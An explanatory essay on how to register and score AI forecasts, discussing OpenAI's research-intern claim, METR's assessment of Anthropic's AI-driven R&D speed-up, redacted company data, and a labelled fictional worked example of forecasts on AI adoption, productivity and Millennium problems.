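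Researchers who run out of long tasks can still say that a model's horizon exceeds some length. That is enough to resolve a question such as "Will the horizon exceed 40 hours by the end of 2027?", but not to score a quantile forecast whose 90% value is 300 hours. Forecasters should therefore specify in advance how to score the forecast if the only result is a lower bound, and which version of the task set counts. Adding longer tasks can change the estimates for older models too, so a trend that combines scores from two versions may show a jump caused by the new tasks rather than by better models.

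## Can outsiders check forecasts when companies hold the data?

Forecasts of how much AI will speed up AI research, such as the uplift estimates in *AI 2027*, are hard for outsiders to check because a few companies hold much of the evidence and decide what to measure and publish. Public benchmark scores are easier to check, since anyone can look them up, even when the test has become too easy. The speed-up forecasts matter a great deal because faster research would bring forward most of AI's other effects.

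### OpenAI's research intern

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a livestream that the company was on course to have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028* (Bellan, 2025) reported a deadline and a job title for the assistant, but no test it had to pass. Other writers described the assistant differently. S5 Labs' *OpenAI's Path to Autonomous AI Researchers* (2026) described a system that could independently tackle specific research problems from start to finish, while *OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline for an AI Research Intern* described one that would run experiments, analyse data and make small scientific discoveries.

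OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, declared the research intern goal met "according to our measurements". It defines a research intern as a system that handles "well-defined research tasks" under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person "a few days". This definition is easier to satisfy than either earlier description because it doesn't require independence or discoveries. It also sets no success rate. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the result.

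One measurement showed that by mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, or about 25 hours of agent running time for each eight-hour day a person worked. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that this figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent's running time counts toward the total whether or not it succeeds.

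OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded and how long each task would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose from January to July. But among successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours, more than half required someone to step in at least once.

The calculation left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which can change the result. If the classifier can't judge 20% of tasks and agents succeed at half of the rest, the true success rate could be anywhere from 40%, if all the uncertain tasks failed, to 60%, if they all succeeded. A forecast of "more than half" then couldn't be judged right or wrong.

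OpenAI published a second post with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), on 18 November. It covered the use and cost of agents, researchers' opinions of them, the amount of code and number of experiments, and an index of model capability called the OpenAI ECI. In October, agents working without help completed an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, notes that the results were uneven, with agents succeeding at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model.

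Two to four hours is also much less than the "few days" in OpenAI's definition. A registered forecast that agents would complete at least half of these shorter tasks unaided by October would have been narrowly wrong, although OpenAI had declared its goal met a month earlier.

### What a registered goal would need

OpenAI could have turned the intern goal into a registered forecast by setting aside a few hundred research tasks in October 2025 and recording how long people took to do some of them. It would also have needed to state the required success rate, how many times a person could step in, and who outside the company would judge the results.

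Keeping the tasks fixed matters because an average success rate depends on what researchers ask agents to do. With the November figures, an equal mix of monitoring and inference code would give a success rate of 52%. If monitoring made up three-quarters of the tasks, the rate would be 65.5%, even though the agents were no better at either. OpenAI's researchers used agents much more for monitoring in August than in January. The average can also understate progress, since researchers may give agents harder tasks as the agents improve.

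A company's goal also differs from a forecast because it has no probability attached. A company that misses an ambitious target may have given itself only a 30% chance of meeting it. A company can also help its own prediction come true by moving staff and computing power to a project that is falling behind, much as Brynjolfsson helped his come true with his dashboard. OpenAI could fix the first problem by publishing a probability with each goal.

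The next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, can still be interpreted in different ways. S5 Labs described a system that makes discoveries without human intervention, while OpenAI's September post describes one that works under human supervision. OpenAI could specify which it means now, before anyone knows which version it will be able to build.

Epoch AI has tried a test that might suit the 2028 goal. AI models try to find a new machine-learning technique that improves performance as much as one in a recent paper they have never seen. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that the best attempts achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars of computing time. A registered goal could require AI to match the improvement in at least half of 20 such papers. So far Epoch AI has published results for only one, and a single paper might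 suit AI unusually well or badly.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic has let outsiders examine much more of its data. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. They did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

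METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. It based this mainly on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

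METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If progress is now twice as fast, this could mean 80% of the extra speed, so AI made progress 1.8 times as fast. It could also mean 80% of the doubling on a logarithmic scale, so AI made progress about 1.74 times as fast (2^0.8). A forecast that AI would make progress at least 1.75 times as fast would be right on the first reading and wrong on the second.

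Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable.

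An earlier Anthropic report shows how much missing details can matter. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the company told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator. Someone who had bet on a factor of two would have appeared to lose clearly, even though the private evidence was almost evenly balanced.

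Anthropic's safety policy also contains a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which the company can meet by either observing or expecting a large enough speed-up. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended S-1, the document that US companies file before selling shares to the public, that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones. A forecast that Anthropic would declare the threshold met in 2026 was therefore right, but the declaration doesn't establish whether AI had already caused the speed-up, because it is partly a forecast.

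The expectation clause makes sense for a safety policy, since a company should prepare before a danger arrives, but a forecasting question should keep the two routes separate. METR also differed from Anthropic on timing. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

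### One forecast, different verdicts

By contrast, Decrypt reported in October 2026 that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal index of capability had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The following month, however, The News International quoted Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, as saying that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

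Suppose someone had forecast in 2025 that AI would at least double the pace of AI research by October 2026, without specifying a company or a measure.

| Company | Measure | Result | Was the forecast right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Code added per day, compared with 2021–2024 | 8 times as much | Yes |
| Anthropic | Growth in its benchmark index, compared with its earlier rate | 1.9 times as fast (1.5–2.8) | Narrowly wrong, but too uncertain to call |
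| All developers | Growth in benchmark scores, as calculated by METR | 1.4 times as fast | No |
| OpenAI | Share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents complete unaided | 46%, up from 23% | The share doubled, but it doesn't measure pace |
| Google DeepMind | Growth in its internal capability index | Steady | No |

The companies may be progressing at different speeds, but nobody can tell how much of the variation comes from the measures they use. Code output is especially hard to interpret. If coding took half of a researcher's time and AI made it eight times as fast, the researcher would work only 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/8) = 1.8 times as fast overall. Kwa, a METR researcher, used several economic models to estimate that coding agents had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers (Kwa 2026). The estimate assumes that the extra code is as good as the old code, and others at METR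 disagree with the conclusion. Doubling each researcher's output also wouldn't necessarily double the pace of progress, because experiments still wait for computing power.

Staff estimates of how much AI helps are no easier to interpret. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and criticised a staff survey for its sample size, framing and lack of detailed questions. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. In METR's 2025 experiment, programmers believed that AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down.

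### What LEAP asked instead

LEAP's organisers covered AI research in Wave 4, which ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, panelists forecast outcomes that outsiders could hope to observe:

| Measure | Starting point | Median expert's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming test | Not given | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 |
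| New hires at 15 large technology companies with up to a year's experience | 7% | 7.8% in 2040 |
| Value of top AI companies per employee | $14.2 million | $20 million in 2030, $32 million in 2040 |
| Capacity of the world's very large data centres | 36 gigawatts in 2024 | 92 gigawatts in 2030 |

By the time the institute published its summary, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 33% on the programming test, matching the median forecast for 2030. But a reader pointed out that the relevant set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Four earlier models had solved only one problem each, but together they had solved three different problems.

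These questions are easier to resolve than one about a company's internal speed-up, but their answers are only indirect evidence of that speed-up. A programming score measures what AI can do, not how much it speeds up research. Value per employee could rise because AI is doing more of the work or because investors are too optimistic, and some panelists attributed high valuations to a bubble. How openly companies report data also affects ordinary questions. Superforecaster Dan Mayland told the Forecasting Research Institute that when predicting driverless taxi trips, he had to consider whether other companies would report their data as clearly as Waymo.

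In a small pilot study by METR and the institute, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), eight experts and ten superforecasters directly estimated the chance of a speed-up in which, before 2029, AI would make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median expert gave this 20% and the median superforecaster 8%.

The study measured progress in "effective compute", which combines computing power with better algorithms. If a new model uses twice as much computing power, and its algorithms need half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. Tripling the pace for two years means fitting six years of growth into two. If effective compute had been growing fourfold a year (an invented figure), the forecast would require 4⁶ = 4,096-fold growth in two years, or 64-fold a year.

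Resolving the question properly would require an estimate of how much extra computing power a company's old algorithms would have needed to match its new model. The study assigned this judgement to a hypothetical panel of experts, who would probably want the estimates of algorithmic progress that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment.

### Why companies withhold data

Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." OpenAI promises to keep reporting on its progress but wants to protect security and proprietary information. These reasons are plausible, since rivals could learn that a line of research was worth pursuing just from an estimate of how much a new algorithm helped.

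Secrecy can still hide the evidence that readers most need. When Anthropic's Mythos Preview model improved unexpectedly fast, the company attributed the gains it could identify to human research, not to AI. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, from Forecasting AI Futures, quotes Anthropic acknowledging that its most direct evidence came from interviews with the researchers involved, and that this evidence was also the hardest to substantiate publicly.

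### Checking private data

Forecasters could name an outside evaluator in advance. The evaluator would need to publish only its answer to the question, so a forecast could be scored despite redactions, though readers would have to trust the evaluator. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about Anthropic even though it couldn't share much of the evidence. The question should also specify how to handle an uncertain answer. If the plausible range is 1.3 to 3, the true value could easily fall on either side of a threshold of two. A rule such as "METR's central estimate is at least two" would settle the question even though the estimate is imprecise.

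An evaluator also depends on the company for access. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It took no payment for the Anthropic assessment but received free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. For a separate evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) discloses that Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. A funder or government could reduce this dependence by guaranteeing access for several years.

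Companies could also seal their forecasts. They would publish a digital fingerprint of the text, known as a hash, on a dated public record today, and release the text itself two years later, when the details would be less useful to rivals. If the forecast is short, the company should add a long random code to the text before computing the hash. Otherwise, readers who knew that the text was a standard sentence with a speed-up between 1.0 and 10.0 could try all 91 values to one decimal place and see which one matched.

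A sealed forecast proves when the company wrote it, but not that the company later measured the outcome honestly. If the company also sealed its monthly measurements, it couldn't revise old figures unnoticed. It would still have to number its forecasts and set a date for opening them all.

Outsiders can check some forecasts against public measures, without having to trust the companies. The Epoch Capabilities Index covers models from all three companies on one scale. In October 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) put Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in joint first place, with Gemini 4 Argon close behind. A forecast about how fast the top score will rise would have the same answer whichever company the forecaster had in mind. But the index can't show how much of the rise AI caused, and outsiders can't test models that companies keep to themselves. METR's evaluators are also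 finding it harder to measure the abilities that matter for AI research, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

Governments could require companies to report their progress. OpenAI says that it and other companies should have to publicly track their progress towards AI that improves itself, and *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist has called for mandatory safety rules. If a law only required companies to report "progress", their figures would be as hard to compare as those in the table above, so the law would need to define the measure. If a high figure triggered restrictions, companies would have a reason to choose methods that gave a low one. Any measure written into law could also soon become useless, since scores on Anthropic's own benchmarks are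 already close to the maximum. A more flexible law could require each company to register its measures and forecasts with a regulator every January, then report results on the same measures a year later. The company could then no longer choose its definition of success after seeing the results, and the regulator could keep sensitive details confidential for a fixed period.

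## A registration worked through from claim to score

A small research group can register useful forecasts without a regulator's help or any private data. Suppose one group believes that AI is spreading quickly through American business, will soon raise productivity and is already changing science. It wants to publish three forecasts on 15 December 2026, one for each part of that claim. The starting values and past trends in this example are real, but the group, its forecasts and the outcomes are fictional.

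### The share of businesses that use AI

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they have recently used AI. Each survey goes to 200,000 businesses from a panel of 1.2 million, so each business answers once every 12 weeks (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). Single surveys are noisy. In Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which reproduces the Bureau's figures, AI use in healthcare falls from 18.9% to 17.5% between two surveys in early 2026, then recovers. An average of six consecutive surveys is steadier and covers the whole panel once.

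The Bureau changed its question twice within a year. In November 2025, it stopped asking whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services" and began asking whether it used AI in "any of its business functions". Among companies with at least 250 employees, reported use was about 12% in September 2025 under the old question and about 30% by February 2026 under the new one. In October 2026, after an executive order, the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" and reminded businesses of the old name.

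The new name seems to have made little difference to the headline figure. Continuing the earlier trend would have given 24.3% and 24.6% in the next two surveys, and the results were 24.2% and 25.0%. But IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that uncertain answers had risen to 13.9%, though nobody has shown that the new name caused the rise. The Bureau includes those businesses in the total when it calculates the percentage using AI. If 25% say "yes" and 13.9% don't know, the figure is 29% among businesses that gave a definite answer. The registration therefore has to specify which percentage counts.

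For the baseline, the group uses the 24 surveys between the two changes. The six-survey average rose from 17.9% to 23.3% in 36 weeks, with successive 12-week gains of 1.0, 1.9 and 2.5 points. The target period is 102 weeks after the last of these averages, or 8.5 steps of 12 weeks. The average gain gives the baseline's middle value:

23.3 + 8.5 × 1.8 = 38.6, or about 39%

The slowest gain gives 32% and the fastest gives 45%. These serve as the 10% and 90% values. This range is crude, but anyone can reproduce it. A different trend would give a very different baseline. In *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, Poleg estimates growth of 4.4 points a year under the old question, which would put the middle value at 32%.

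The group needs a fallback because the question could easily change again. The form for the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025) shows that the survey's official approval expires on 31 May 2028, before the target period. In September 2026, the Bureau was also consulting on further changes to its AI questions, according to Learn Laws' *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026).

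Another survey can't directly replace the Census survey, because their levels differ too much. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) puts adoption in late 2025 at about 18% of firms in the Census data, while about 41% of individuals in the Real-Time Population Survey used generative AI for work. The group can instead apply the second survey's proportional growth to the last comparable Census average. If that average is 30%, and individual use then rises from 50% to 60%, the fallback answer is 30% × 60/50 = 36%.

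The registration refers to "employer businesses" because the survey leaves out people who work for themselves without staff. The survey also excludes farms, railways and a few other industries, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026).

> This forecast is for the percentage of US employer businesses that report using AI in any business function in the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. "Do not know" answers stay in the total. The result is the average of the six surveys covering two-week periods that end from 9 July to 17 September 2028, using the figures as they stand on 15 December 2028. An attachment gives the full question. There is a 10% chance of a result below 31%, a 50% chance of one below 40% and a 90% chance of one below 52%. The baseline's corresponding values are 32%, 39% and 45%. A new name for AI in the survey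 does not affect how the question is resolved. If the Bureau changes which uses or businesses count, the resolver will apply the Bureau's own conversion between the two versions. If there is no conversion, or if fewer than four of the six surveys appear, the resolver will scale the last comparable six-survey average by the growth since then in generative AI use at work, as measured by the Real-Time Population Survey. Ana Reyes, an economist outside the group, will resolve the question. It is void only if the fallback survey has no figure for the second half of 2028 by 30 June 2029.

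A resolver should have no stake in the answer and should agree to the job beforehand. The rule for voiding questions must leave no room for judgement, or a group could void the questions it was losing. The group should list any void questions alongside its scores. Worked examples, such as the 36% calculation above and the settlement examples in Fradkin and Karger's Manifund plan, can reveal a gap in the rules before anyone depends on them.

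### Productivity growth

The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the full history of its productivity index in one file. The group will take both quarters from the same version of that file:

Average growth = (index for Q3 2028 / index for Q3 2026)^(1/2) − 1

Using the 2026 file for the starting value would mix real growth with revisions. Early in 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its figures for hours worked in six consecutive quarters, which raised its productivity figures even though its output figures hadn't changed.

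The starting quarter was also unusually strong, with the fastest growth since 2020. If 1% of its level turns out to be temporary, that will lower average growth over the next two years by about half a point.

The baseline's middle value is 2.3%, the average since the end of 2019. The group bases the range on EPI's finding that growth over the past five years differs from growth over the next five by 0.9 points on average. If such errors follow a bell curve, about 80% of them are smaller than 1.4 points, which gives a range from 0.9% to 3.7%. This range is probably a little narrow, since average growth varies more over two years than over five.

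> This forecast concerns average annual growth in US nonfarm business labour productivity from the third quarter of 2026 to the third quarter of 2028, calculated from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' revised release for the later quarter. There is a 10% chance of growth below 1.6%, a 50% chance below 2.8% and a 90% chance below 4.0%. The baseline's values are 0.9%, 2.3% and 3.7%. Ana Reyes will resolve the question, using the series for the whole business sector if the Bureau stops publishing this one. The question is void if neither series covers both quarters by 30 June 2029.

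The business-sector series is a close substitute. Both series grew by 2.4% over the year to the third quarter of 2026. The deadline allows about six months for delays. The Productivity Institute notes that figures for the third quarter of 2025 came out two months late because of the government shutdown.

### Solved mathematical problems

For science, the group wants a number that a public body announces. Ren and Khoja (2025), in *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, gave a 70% chance that at least four of the seven Millennium Prize Problems would be solved by 2040. They didn't define "solved", so the group counts the problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has accepted a solution (one so far).

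At the historical rate of about one solution per 175 problem-years, there is a 16% chance of at least one more solution within five years and an 84% chance that the count will stay at one. The baseline's 10% and 50% values are therefore both one, and its 90% value is two because 84% is less than 90%.

> This forecast is for the number of Millennium Prize Problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute will have announced, by 31 December 2031, that a solution meets its prize conditions. A solution counts even if nobody receives or accepts the money, and whether or not AI helped. The forecast's 10%, 50% and 90% values are 1, 2 and 3, and the baseline's are 1, 1 and 2. If the institute closes or stops judging solutions, three mathematicians named in an attachment will apply its 2026 rules and decide by majority. Ana Reyes will record the result. The question is void if fewer than two of the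 three can serve.

The rule about money matters because a dispute over credit could delay payment long after mathematicians have accepted the proof. The forecast partly measures how fast referees and the institute work, and a separate question covers AI's contribution.

### What would change the group's mind

These forecasts could all prove accurate without settling any argument about AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found that executives expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% over three years. That is less than half a point a year, while the group's own productivity forecast spans 2.4 points between its 10% and 90% values. Any result in that range could occur whether the executives were right or wrong.

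Another disagreement in the survey would be hard to score. Executives expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over three years, while employees expected it to add 0.5%. A firm's headcount changes for many reasons, and nobody publishes how much of the change is due to AI.

A better question is whether fewer than 65% of firms will report no effect on productivity when the executives are surveyed again. The group sets the threshold at 65% because that is halfway between the roughly 90% of firms that reported no effect over the past three years and the 40% that expected none over the next three. People who trust the executives' expectations might give this a 90% chance, while people who think organisations change slowly might give it only 10%.

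Suppose the group gives the first view a 40% chance of being right. If the result is below 65%, its confidence in that view should rise to:

(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 86%

If the result is 65% or more, the same calculation gives 7%. The group registers both numbers so it can't later dismiss an unwelcome result as unimportant. It should also ask the researchers whether they plan to repeat the survey, because the question will be void if they haven't published new results by June 2029. Executives could misjudge AI's effect, as METR's programmers did, so the group treats this as a test of what firms will report, not of AI's true effect.

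Readers also need something to check before 2028. The group adds three questions that settle within a year:

| Early indicator | Known by | Group's probability |
|---|---|---|
| The six-survey average for AI use in the third quarter of 2027 is above 31%, roughly the baseline's path | October 2027 | 55% |
| Productivity grows by more than 2.3% over the year to the third quarter of 2027, in the first release | November 2027 | 50% |
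| A refereed journal publishes a proof that settles the Navier–Stokes problem | 30 November 2027 | 45% |

The third matters because publication starts the institute's two-year wait.

Businesses' plans may give another early signal. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 20% and 23% of businesses in surveys from December 2025 to May 2026 expected to be using AI within six months. The average had reached 23.3% by the autumn. Plans were less reliable in late 2023, when businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months but it grew by only 14%, according to a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper described by TechInformed. The Federal Reserve (2026) found that plans from the start of 2025 matched actual use by the end of June.

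Because the forecasts are linked, the group also registers a 30% chance that AI use and productivity growth will both exceed their median forecasts. If the two were unrelated, the chance would be 25%.

### Scoring the forecasts

Suppose that 43% of businesses use AI in the target period. The quantile loss for the group's forecast is:

0.1 × (43 − 31) + 0.5 × (43 − 40) + 0.1 × (52 − 43) = 1.2 + 1.5 + 0.9 = 3.6

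The baseline's loss is 1.1 + 2.0 + 0.2 = 3.3, which is slightly better. With invented outcomes for the other two trends, the full results are:

| Trend | Forecast | Baseline | Outcome | Forecast's loss | Baseline's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses using AI (%) | 31, 40, 52 | 32, 39, 45 | 43 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Productivity growth (% a year) | 1.6, 2.8, 4.0 | 0.9, 2.3, 3.7 | 2.9 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
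| Millennium problems solved | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

On AI use, the group's median was closer to the outcome than the baseline's, but its 90% value was much too high. That high value would have helped if adoption had surged to 55%, when the group's loss would have been 12.6 and the baseline's 19.3.

The group can't add up the raw losses, because AI use has larger numbers and would dominate the total. It can instead divide each loss by the baseline's, which gives 1.09, 0.50 and 0.33, an average of 0.64. That is about a third better than the baselines, but part of the margin comes from mathematics, where the baseline ignored the two proofs of 2026 and anyone who had read the news could have beaten it. Without that question, the average is 0.80.

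Two wins out of three are also very weak evidence of skill, because a group with no advantage over the baselines would win at least two of three unrelated questions half the time. The productivity forecast's good score doesn't show that AI caused the growth.

### Where to register

Imai and colleagues compared the main research registries, including the American Economic Association's registry and the Open Science Framework (OSF), a free site for storing research plans and data. Neither was designed to score forecasts.

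| Place | Does it freeze the text? | Does it record updates? | Does it keep scores? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSF | Yes, including attached files | Yes, as dated versions | No |
| American Economic Association registry | Earlier versions remain on record | Yes | No |
| Metaculus | Not completely, since staff can clarify the rules | Yes, for each forecaster | Yes |
| Dated public file | Only if an outside archive keeps a copy | Only if the owner keeps the full history | Only if the owner calculates them |

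OSF seems the best place for the full registration. The economists' registry is for experiments, and this group isn't running one. AsPredicted, another site that Imai and colleagues reviewed, locks everything except the title, but it doesn't accept attachments and lets authors keep a registration private forever. OSF lets authors hide a registration for up to four years, which would be long enough to conceal a failed forecast for 2028. The group should therefore make its text public immediately.

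The group could also post the questions on Metaculus, which would calculate scores and provide a crowd forecast that is harder to beat than a trend line. If the site's editors want different wording, the group should treat the reworded version as a separate question and leave the OSF text unchanged.

### Repairing two published predictions

Ren and Khoja's predictions are better than most because each has a deadline and a probability. They name the mathematician Daniel Litt to judge whether AI can write a number theory paper good enough for a leading journal, and they limit the computing budget to $100,000 a paper. Some of their other questions are much less precise.

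| Published version | Repaired version |
|---|---|
| AI hallucinations will be "a ~fixed problem by the end of 2028" (85%) | In January 2029, an evaluator named in this registration will put 2,000 new factual questions to five public AI systems with web access. At least one system will answer 90% or more of them and make a false claim in fewer than 1% of its answers. The question is void if the evaluator publishes no results by 30 June 2029. |
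| By the end of 2028, AI will be "at least as big a political issue as abortion" (85%) | In Gallup's polls from July to December 2028, the average share of Americans who name AI or technology as the country's most important problem will at least equal the share who name abortion. A tie counts as "yes". The question is void if Gallup reports both figures in fewer than three polls. |

Under Ren and Khoja's notes, the question about hallucinations can be answered "yes" in several ways. It is enough if people widely acknowledge that AI systems with internet access almost never invent facts, or if a leading lab shows on its own tests that its model hallucinates about a hundredth as often as GPT-4. A lab could therefore settle the question with a test it designed. The repaired version also requires systems to answer most of the questions, because a system that always said "I don't know" would never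 make a false claim.

The political question has no measure, and voters' priorities, campaign spending and the number of new laws could each give a different answer. Few people name technology as the top national problem in Gallup's measure, so a small change could decide the result. Ren and Khoja separately gave a 45% chance that AI would be among voters' five most important issues before the 2028 election. That is easier to measure, though they would still need to name a poll.

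The forecasters would have to replace both 85% probabilities with new ones for the repaired version, because its questions are different and, in the case of hallucinations, probably harder.

### Changing a forecast without erasing it

The group will learn a lot between 2026 and 2028, and it should be free to revise its forecast. Most of the economists in Imai and colleagues' survey thought researchers could depart from a registered plan as much as they liked, provided they documented and explained the changes. A forecaster can follow the same rule by leaving the original entry in place and adding a dated one with the old values, the new values and the reason for the change.

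Suppose AI use averages 34% in the third quarter of 2027, well above the baseline's path. Twelve months after registering, the group raises its three values to 38%, 44% and 53%. With the final result of 43%, the updated forecast has a loss of 2.0, compared with 3.6 for the original. The original stood for about 12 months and the update for the remaining nine, so the average weighted by time is:

(12 × 3.6 + 9 × 2.0) / 21 = 2.9

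The group could therefore report a loss of 3.6, 2.9 or 2.0, so its registration should state which will be the headline score. The original forecast's score is the best choice because it tests what the group knew when it made the claim. Any updated forecast also needs an updated baseline. By the end of 2027, extending the trend since 2026 would give about 45%, so comparing the new forecast with the old baseline of 39% would give the group credit for information already in the trend.

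The group should treat mistakes the same way as changes of mind. If it finds a mistyped number, it should add a correction and publish both scores, keeping the original text as the official entry. If the rules turn out to be ambiguous, Reyes should publish her interpretation before the outcome is known, and the group should leave the question's wording unchanged.
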